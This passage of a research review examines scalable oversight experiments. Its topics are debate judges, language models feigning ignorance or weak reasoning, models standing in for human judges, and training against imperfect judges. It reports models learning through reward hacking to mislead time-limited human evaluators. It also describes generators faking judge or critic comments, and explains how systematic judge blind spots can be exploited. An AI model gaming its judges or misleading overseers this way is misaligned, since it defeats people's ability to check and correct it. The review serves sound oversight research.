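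A judge in an oversight experiment is usually in the second situation. Experimenters ask which debater is right, not whether the judge knows the hidden fact, and that fact can influence the verdict without appearing in the judge's explanation.

On these indirect questions, models trained to reason did much better than the others, with success rates of 48% to 72% for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 and 13% to 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This need not contradict the forecasting result, because the two tests require different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted a success when the model switched to the older one. A model can work out that somebody in 2018 would say 2020, and give that answer, while knowing what happened. A forecaster has no such definite answer to work out. It must estimate how unsure it would have been, just as a judge feigning ignorance must estimate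 how convincing an argument would have seemed, and people find such estimates hard too.

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write two sentences before answering, one restating the limit on their knowledge and one recalling relevant facts with their dates. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, whereas telling it to think step by step cut the rate to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that free reasoning brings up the facts the model is supposed not to know. They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever happened, telling it to act as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of each event. Asking for the two sentences first raised its success rate from 72% to 89.5%, so the model still revealed that it knew of roughly one event in ten.

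### Pretending to reason badly

Models are even worse at feigning weak reasoning. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests that more than 2,300 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The pupils had the text in front of them, so their mistakes mostly reflected limited reading and reasoning skills, or lapses of attention. Balog and Bakken told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would and warned them that the pupil might not always be right. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, while the real pupils used for comparison scored 68.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable models tested, scored highest.

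*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with over 20 models on medical, English and maths exams. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths questions fell from 92.4% to 91.4%.

Some older models did get worse on request, but by unpredictable amounts. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave models a detailed description of a pupil who struggles with maths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally solved 99% of the problems. It solved 74% with the description, 93% when an example of a weak pupil's answer was added, and 27% when asked to revise its answers to fit the role better. OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99% throughout, although its reasoning read quite differently in the two roles. An experimenter who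 judged a model's weakness by how unsure it sounded could wrongly conclude that it was performing worse.

To match the average score of real pupils, Balog and Bakken told two models to answer only 65% to 70% of questions correctly. The instruction had no effect on Llama 3.3, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of the pupils' average. They also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched, but the questions the simulated pupils then got wrong were almost unrelated to those that real pupils found hard. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.1, compared with 0.845 between two groups of real pupils.

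The pattern of a judge's errors matters more for oversight than the average error rate. If the errors are random, a researcher can remove most of them by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. But a judge who can't follow a certain kind of argument will get it wrong every time, and an AI system can learn which kinds of argument the judge gets wrong.

Balog and Bakken had more success when they took information away from the model. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered from its notes without the text. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 4 points of the pupils' average, while GPT-5.4 was 13 points off. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four the model ranked as most important. So the method seems to work by creating a knowledge gap, without weakening the model's reasoning.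 It reproduced the pupils' average much better than their particular mistakes. For Llama and Gemini, the rank correlation between question difficulty for pupils and for the model was only about 0.3.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

In the forecasting tests, the knowledge the model was told to ignore was in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A researcher can't find the outcome of an election there and delete it. Sometimes the knowledge is in the prompt instead, as when a model receives a whole story and is told to judge a debate as if it hadn't read the story. The evidence for these cases is more encouraging, at least for the strongest models.

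In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in 480 short scenes. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. The model can read the Spanish, but its character shouldn't be able to translate it. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracts the share of replies that mention the twin's secret from the share that mention the scene's own secret. A result of 100 points would mean that every reply gave away the secret.

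| Leak in points when the companion asks what was said | Language the character doesn't know | Speech the character can't hear |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Across all the companion's questions, including vaguer ones such as what to do next, the open-weight models leaked 67 and 72 points, even though most of them correctly said, when asked separately, that the character hadn't heard or understood the speech. The proprietary models passed on about 99% of what their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't withholding the rest out of general caution.

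So feigning ignorance is possible. These models are also newer than most of those in the forecasting tests. More reasoning helped at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leak for unknown languages fell from 26 points to 3 at a high reasoning setting. But compliance depended on details that shouldn't matter. When Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the description of the character and other parts of the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

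Zhang's main measure counts only secrets that a reply mentions, but a secret could affect a judge's verdict without appearing in her explanation. Zhang tested for this in four open-weight models by having characters choose between two places to search. Changing the secret moved the characters' choices by 49 to 63 points. Zhang didn't run this test on the proprietary models, so a secret that their replies don't mention could still affect their verdicts.

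In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used twins to look for this kind of silent influence from knowledge in the weights. For each of 178 obscure but real products, substances and organisations, they invented a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. Five models from OpenAI and Google rated both on a seven-point scale while playing people who had never heard of either. If the models could set their knowledge aside, the real item and its twin should get about the same rating.

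Both models kept to the role when asked directly, and neither claimed to recognise a real item in the 96 questions it was given. But they rated items with favourable documented facts 0.32 points above their twins on average, and 72 of these 88 items scored higher than their twins. The effect is modest compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when models played experts. Part of the effect might not be leakage, since a person who has never heard of psyllium husk may still trust it more than "Psyllyer humb". Lee and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how large that preference would be.

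On average, the models rated the unfavourable items almost the same as their twins, but this average hid leaks in opposite directions. For food additives and household chemicals, where the questions asked about the danger fairly directly, the models rated the real items 0.36 points lower. For companies and civic organisations, they rated the real ones 0.44 points higher, perhaps because a familiar name is reassuring even when the organisation has a bad record. Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the data, so somebody should test it again.

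Leaving knowledge out of the prompt is much simpler than asking a model to ignore it. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what their character could perceive, the leak fell to zero, and the models still reported what they were allowed to know. In experiments with hidden stories, researchers likewise never show the judge the text. Feigned ignorance therefore works best for knowledge that researchers can simply withhold, and they would need it most for knowledge in the weights, where the evidence that it works is weakest.

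### How leaks distort an oversight experiment

Suppose a judge has instructions to feign ignorance, but on a share *ℓ* of the questions her hidden knowledge leaks and she gets the answer right. On the other questions she is right with probability *u* alone and *h* with the help of a debate. Then the experimenter measures

$$\text{alone} = \ell + (1-\ell)u, \qquad \text{with debate} = \ell + (1-\ell)h$$

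and the apparent benefit of debate is $(1-\ell)(h-u)$. Here is an invented example in which half the questions leak:

| | Truly ignorant judge | Leaking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering alone | 50% | 75% |
| Right after a debate | 70% | 85% |
| Benefit of debate | 20 points | 10 points |
| Believes a lone adviser's false claim | 40% | 20% |

The leak halves the apparent benefit of debate, so a researcher might drop a method that works. It also makes oversight look safer than it is. The judge reaches 85% and rejects most of the adviser's lies largely because she already knew the answers. An overseer judging a superhuman system's discoveries won't have that advantage.

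Reporting the share of the gap that debate recovers solves part of the problem. If the judge would score 90% when given the facts, the debate recovers 20 of 40 points, or half the gap. For the leaking judge, whose ceiling is 95%, it recovers 10 of 20 points, which is also half. But this works only when the experimenter measures the ceiling with the same leaking judge. With a ceiling of 90% taken from human experts, the debate would seem to recover 10 of 15 points, or two-thirds.

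The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the debate doesn't change how much knowledge leaks. If free reasoning can bring forbidden facts to the surface, as Asai and colleagues suspect, a debate full of names and dates probably can too. If a debate's arguments were useless but it raised the share of leaked questions from 20% to 50%, the judge's accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, and the experimenter would credit the debate with the 15-point gain. Direct answering, which Carro and colleagues use to separate the effect of debate from what judges already know, wouldn't reveal this, because the extra knowledge surfaces only during the debate.

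Debate experiments have already used models to play particular people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge while playing those people, with the same backgrounds and beliefs. The people were right 70.1% of the time and their imitations up to 78.5%. A researcher who tested only the imitations would have overestimated the people's accuracy by up to about 8 points.

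Leaked knowledge can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o without a role had the same knowledge and scored only 69.8%. The role seems to have made it a better judge, which Rahman and colleagues regard as promising for oversight. It may be promising if the aim is to find accurate judges, but the imitations were poor stand-ins for people. They gave the same verdict as the person they were playing in 66.1% of debates, and two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time.

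Before an experiment, a researcher can check how much the judge already knows. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for stock predictions by giving a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news, and seeing whether it still predicts a rise or fall. For debate, the researcher can ask the judge the question several times without showing it the debate. The prompt should not tell the judge to feign ignorance, because models told to do so deny knowledge they then use. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge would have passed this check, since it did no better than chance without the story.

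The alternative is a judge that never had the knowledge. The models in *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, were trained only on text written before a given year, so they have no knowledge of later events to suppress. But each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, far fewer than today's strongest models use, so a judge made this way would probably have a reasoning gap as well as a knowledge gap.

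## People and language models judging the same debates

Researchers can test how well models stand in for human overseers by giving both the same debates. Carro and colleagues did this with eight judge models and with 507 people in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements on ten topics in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

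Each topic has a true general stance and a false one, and ten pairs of specific statements that follow from them. One false stance is that nobody has built an aircraft that flies reliably faster than sound. In one debate on this topic, one copy argues that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argues that the government only paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Each debater has three turns of up to 100 words and no verified quotations.

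People chose between the general stances, then between the specific statements, and then read a debate and chose between the specific statements again. They mostly had a knowledge gap, because the questions take little reasoning and the six short speeches take only a few minutes to read. Carro and colleagues also excluded people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, which probably removed many people with a time gap.

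### What people gained

Of the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy. Of its 80 judges, 51.3% were right beforehand and 48.8% afterwards, as they abandoned right answers about as readily as they corrected wrong ones. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%.

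The starting figure of 41.3% is below the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the people believed the false general stance, and those people picked the right specific statement only 20% of the time. A group that starts below 50% can improve just by guessing again, and the final figure of 57.6% of 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing. But if everyone had guessed again, about half of the 38 people who started with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one, and only four did.

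In two of the other experiments, people judged a debate alone before discussing it with a group. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the one in the smaller sample, and it begins from a more typical starting accuracy.

Some of what people learned from the debates may have applied to other statements on the same topic. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Those who had believed the false stance scored 31% before the debate and 48% after it. This evidence is weak because the questions before and after the debate differed, and the whole group's final score of 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

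### The models' head start

Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time, and four other proprietary models scored between 85% and 93%. These models already had most of the facts the people lacked. After the debates, Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, not a significant change (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and they acknowledge that these models had little room to improve. The results also fit the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed, since a critic can't add much if the judge already has the answer.

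How much a debate helps depends on how many wrong answers there are to correct. If a judge starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of her wrong answers and abandons a share *m* of her right ones, her final accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-m) + (1-a)c$$

Accuracy rises only if the judges' initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *m*), where *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that they correct and *m* is the share of initially right answers that they change to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues report how many judges switched in each direction, so we can calculate *c* and *m* and estimate how each judge would have done from a different initial accuracy. Rahman and colleagues, who had people judge debates about COVID-19, give enough detail to do the same for their participants.

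| Judge | Before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Estimate from a 41% start | Estimate from an 85% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41%, 58% | 35% | 11% | 58% | 81% |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63%, 70% | 45% | 15% | 61% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 79% | 18% | 10% | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 85% | 30% | 6% | 56% | 84% |
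| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 90% | 43% | 1% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93%, 96% | 43% | 0% | 66% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 91% | 63% | 6% | 75% | 89% |

On these estimates, all five models would have gained accuracy from debate if they had started at the same accuracy as the people, and three would have ended up more accurate than the people. If both groups of people had started at 85%, they would have lost accuracy, much as Sonnet 4 did. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper contrasts humans, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which don't. For the proprietary models, differences in starting accuracy could explain most of that contrast.

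The estimates are rough because each model got only 14 to 30 answers wrong, and many of those were on the same statements, judged twice with the arguments in a different order. The rates would probably also change with the starting point, because people's correct answers were often guesses, which was uncommon for the models. Some of the models' answers may have been wrongly counted as mistakes, since no specialist checked the statements. For example, some specialists might well accept one stance labelled false, that nobody has yet 3D-printed a human organ.

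Results from the three small open models are stronger evidence against using models as judges. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by about 10 points each, although only Gemma's drop was significant. People starting at 72% would have stayed roughly level, given the switching rates in the table, so the models' starting accuracy doesn't explain the drops. Much of the explanation is a bias towards the argument read first, which more facts wouldn't fix. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83% and 42%.

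The prompts add another difference between "before" and "after". The models gave their first answer immediately, as a choice and a confidence score, but the prompt for the final verdict asked them to think step by step. They therefore had more computation as well as a debate. That prompt also told them not to rely on their general knowledge, and the appendix gives no separate version for judges without an assigned belief. If those judges received it too, Sonnet 4 may have lost accuracy partly because it tried to ignore what it knew. (Models follow such instructions unreliably, as the experiments with feigned ignorance found.)

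### False beliefs given by prompt

Carro and colleagues wrote the false general stance into some model judges' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so that those judges would start out wrong. Other judges received the true stance.

| Judge | Given the false belief, before and after debate | Given the true belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
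| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1%, 8.1% | 91.4%, 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7%, 5.6% | 86.4%, 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7%, 26.8% | 89.9%, 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1%, 7.6% | 99.0%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5%, 20.2% | 97.0%, 100% |
| People who already held the belief | 20.0%, 44.4% | 61.7%, 70.2% |

These figures probably reflect GPT-5.2 playing the part it had been given rather than its ability to judge. They would make it one of the worst judges in the study, but with no assigned belief it was right after 90% of the same debates. One sentence about supersonic aircraft can't have removed its ability to follow an argument.

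The instructions encourage this. The system prompt tells the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". The final prompt tells it to rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, but lets it update if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A model that took the first instruction seriously would give the same verdicts as one that couldn't recognise a good argument. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find the instructions contradictory, and that how models handle the conflict may explain some of the mixed results.

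Obedience to the assigned belief fits the results for Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 better than poor judgment does. A judge that can't tell good arguments from bad should drift towards 50%, whatever it believed at first, but these two models moved towards their assigned belief whether it was true or false. Sonnet 4's shifts were not significant in this experiment, but they recurred in all five group experiments made up only of Sonnet 4 judges. The debate format may have made it easier for judges to stick to their assigned belief. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from its general stance, so a judge told that supersonic flight doesn't work could easily see which debater agreed.

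Sonnet 4 did the opposite with a single consultant. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with the true one, as if it deferred to whoever was speaking. The debate prompt, unlike the consultancy prompt, repeats the judge's earlier answer before asking for a verdict. This difference may have contributed, but it probably isn't the main cause, because the group experiments also left out the reminder.

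Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 3.5% to 20.2% is equally hard to interpret. It may weigh arguments better than Sonnet 4, or it may give more weight to the sentence that permits updating. Even after the rise, four-fifths of its verdicts were wrong, although it judged the same statements correctly 91% of the time when it had no role to play.

These judges also differ from people who hold false beliefs. The 45 people in the last row who believed the false stance started with an average confidence of 61% in their specific answers, while the models with false beliefs started between 77% and 96% confident. Thirteen of the 36 people who were wrong switched to the right answer. A person who has barely heard of mirror-image molecules can hold a mistaken belief about them with little confidence, and the prompts didn't reproduce that.

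Averaging accuracy across true and false assigned beliefs can hide these differences. A judge who always sides with her assigned belief is right half the time if half the beliefs are true. After debate, the five models' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 61%, close to the 57.6% for people, but for very different reasons.

Carro and colleagues also tried to change beliefs inside the small open models, by adjusting their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They had each model answer questions as various characters, such as a research scientist or someone afraid of flying, and found the direction **v** in which its activations then differed from normal. During the experiment they replaced the activations **h** with

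$$\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

This leaves **h** unchanged if it already points far enough in the character's direction, and otherwise pushes it up to the threshold *τ*. Used alone, the method barely gave Llama and Qwen the false beliefs. They chose the false statement only 34% and 37% of the time. It also damaged Gemma's correct knowledge, lowering its accuracy before the debates from 72% to 62% even with characters meant to hold true beliefs.

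A judge could also be given a false belief through training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies models trained on invented documents that present a false claim as fact. Making the documents consistent with the invented scenario and more direct about the claim strengthened the belief considerably, while making them realistic had much less effect. A judge trained this way would have no instruction to stay in character, so its failure to update would be better evidence of poor judgment. A check that takes less work is to keep the prompted belief, then remove the role after the debate and ask the model which statement is true.

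### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. If three judges were each right 58.6% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. With only 72 groups, the closeness of the last two majority figures could be a coincidence, but it's what we'd expect if people misjudge debates for different reasons.

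Panels of three Sonnet 4 judges behaved very differently. After the debate, the majority was right 95.5% of the time when two of the three judges had been given the true belief, but only 12.1% of the time when two had been given the false one. The vote mostly reflected the beliefs the experimenters had assigned, so a researcher who used such panels to estimate the value of a human jury would learn very little.

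### Imitating particular people

In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged more accurately when playing the participants than they did. It scored 77.3% when the debaters couldn't see the judge's profile, compared with 70.1% for the people. Its best score, 78.5%, came from debates in which the debaters had read the profile, but that comparison is less fair because the debaters facing real people knew nothing about them.

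These role prompts are much less demanding than Carro and colleagues'. Each one describes a person's age, politics, education and other characteristics, lists that person's answers to thirteen yes-or-no questions about COVID-19, and then instructs the judge to be analytical and objective. The prompts don't instruct the judge to keep defending the listed answers. That alone could explain why giving the judge a role did much less harm in this study than in Carro and colleagues'.

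GPT-4o may have become a better judge because of other instructions in the prompt rather than the role. Unlike the plain prompt, the prompt with a role also includes instructions to treat evidence as verified only if a web address accompanies it, and to note significant claims made without proper evidence. Giving a judge those instructions without a role would show which part of the prompt helped.

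The profiles also did not help GPT-4o predict a particular person's verdict after a debate, and it did not predict these verdicts very well with or without them. It agreed with the person 67.9% of the time without the profile and 66.1% with it. In consultancies, however, profiles raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

The human score is probably a little high, because Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of their 68 participants for the debates based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained themselves in the earlier consultancies. This selection also makes debate look better relative to consultancy, and it makes the models' lead over people more impressive. But we can't tell where that lead came from. People were right 63.2% of the time before the debates, and Rahman and colleagues give no such figure for the models playing them. GPT-4o's training data probably included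 a great deal about COVID-19, so it may have started well ahead.

### Judges matched on starting accuracy

Neither study supports using a knowledgeable model in place of a person with a knowledge gap. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study learned facts from the debates that the proprietary models mostly knew already, and a false belief given in a prompt isn't the same as ignorance. The models in Rahman and colleagues' study may also have known the facts already.

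The studies provide even less evidence about the reasoning and time gaps. Both used factual claims that need little multi-step inference, so neither tested a reasoning gap. The small models' preference for the first argument is a weakness in weighing arguments, but Carro and colleagues don't report whether people share it. Neither study varied the time limit, so we don't know whether Rahman and colleagues' participants, who took about 11 minutes per task, would have done worse with five minutes or better with an hour.

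A better comparison would use people and models that start with the same accuracy for the same reason. The experimenter could match their knowledge by writing new documents, or by using events that happened after the models' training data ended and that the human participants haven't heard of. Both groups would then start near 50%. Some judges in each group would receive the relevant facts without any arguments, to measure how much of the benefit of debate comes from information alone.

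To study a reasoning gap, an experimenter should use questions that state every premise, as PrOntoQA's logic puzzles do. The experimenter would choose people and models that solve the same share of these questions unaided, then compare them with more skilled people and models. For a time gap, a pilot could find a time limit for people and a token limit for models at which both do equally well alone, and the experiment would then raise both limits. All judges should receive the same instructions, with no role to play, and read the same finished debates in both orders.

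Picking questions that a strong model gets wrong until its score falls to 41% would be an inadequate shortcut, because it would match the accuracies but not the gaps in knowledge. The model would be left with unusually hard or badly labelled questions, while the people would still be missing ordinary facts.

The full experiment would be expensive. It would need around 380 independent verdicts from each group in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between people and models, if about 60% of verdicts are right. Covering all eight combinations of facts, skill and time would take about 3,000 people if each judges one debate, almost six times as many as Carro and colleagues had across all five of their experiments.

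## Training a model against a judge with too little time or reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the verdicts didn't change the judged model. They do when a developer trains a model on them, and if the judge approves certain wrong answers, the model can learn to give them. *Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. (The general term, for any source of reward, is *reward hacking*.)

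The harm from training a model against a weak judge depends on the pattern of the judge's errors as well as their number. Suppose the reviewer at the online shop has four minutes for each program. If she starts at a random place in the code and reads until her time is up, she will miss many faults, but nobody can predict which. If she always runs the same two simple tests, a program only has to pass those two. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

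In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. If the judge approves right answers at a rate TPR and wrong answers at a rate FPR, being right raises the expected reward by

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

With random errors, these rates stay fixed. As long as *J* is above zero, right answers earn more on average, and a lower *J* mainly slows learning. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit that prediction. With systematic errors, the rates can change during training, as in this invented example:

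| Invented judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Always misses one kind of mistake, which 10% of wrong answers contain | 95% | 19% | 0.76 |
| The same judge after training, when 90% of wrong answers contain it | 95% | 91% | 0.04 |

The judge with the blind spot looks better in a single test than the one who errs at random, but after a model is trained against her, her approval carries almost no information.

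Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker reversed some verdicts at random, training took longer but reached a similar accuracy. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also did little harm, because the model learned to avoid that format. But when the checker approved near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it approved any answer containing a certain word, accuracy stalled with one word and collapsed to nearly zero with another. The collapse happened because the model picked up a whole style of answer that went with the word, including invented results. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker had approved very few wrong answers at the start.

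Lack of time tends to cause systematic errors, because hurried people repeatedly take the same shortcuts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a simple version of this. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, and the checker looks only at the last pair. The checker never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer in which only the last pair is correct. Checking a randomly chosen pair would take no longer and would remove the incentive to get only one pair right.

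### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained for approval become better at fooling people who have little time. In one task, the model answered a two-option question from QuALITY and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could write tests and run it.

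These evaluators did not supply the training reward. They judged the models' answers before and after training, while the reward came from automatic substitutes for human approval:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, a model imitating judges from Khan and colleagues' experiment | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
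| QuALITY, a model of users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues report that false approvals rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on programming. These figures are percentage points, and in relative terms evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

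The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, unlike Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, who usually stopped early. On programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. The time limit was the same throughout, so it alone can't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

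But they didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know how many of the false approvals another ten minutes would have prevented.

### What the training judge could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later disputed the QuALITY result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of each story, which by GPT-4o's assessment was too little to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

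They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up. When they hid and shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result also depended on the model or the prompts.

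This is a serious objection, but it leaves part of the original finding untested. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. A model can answer more questions correctly and still become more convincing on the ones it gets wrong. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

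An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who wrote that they had hidden the story on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long text against every answer. They were using a knowledge gap to stand in for a time gap. This works poorly for training, because a hurried reader with the story can still search it for a quotation, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. A model that invents quotations could therefore be caught by that reader, but not by a judge who has no text. Wen and colleagues separately defended shortening the stories as a common result of limited computing power, but it is hard to see what weakness in an overseer the shorter stories represent.

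The programming result is better evidence about the effect of limited time. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Passing them correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). Chandna and colleagues found problems with this experiment too. Training truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they wrote in the earlier version that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

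After training, many of the model's incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluator's first test. People without a time limit had written the full sets, which average 34 tests, so a competent programmer given an afternoon could probably have caught many of these faults.

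The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on tests. A time gap at the start of training could therefore become closer to a reasoning gap by the end, if the model learns to write code that reviewers struggle to understand even when they aren't rushed.

### Generator, critic and rebuttal

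Using a model as the judge during training avoids the difference between Wen and colleagues' reward and their evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2024 comparison of weak judges. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout and solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model began slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

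The *generator* reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The *critic*, the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique. In a longer version, the generator then writes a *rebuttal*. The judge sees the visible text but not the private reasoning, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Averaging the votes reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, minus any penalties for breaking format or length rules. For example, if six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25 before penalties.

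For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one generator against the same judge without a critic, and another with rewards based on an answer key. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included fake comments from the judge or the critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge and its allotted time hadn't changed, so the generator had apparently learned to write solutions that the judge didn't examine closely.

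With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on problems held back from training were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. The gap recovered is therefore

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The result depends on a small difference. If the true peak without a critic were one point higher, the gap recovered would fall to about 30%. The ceiling also comes from a single training run, while the results without a critic come from three runs and those with a critic come from four.

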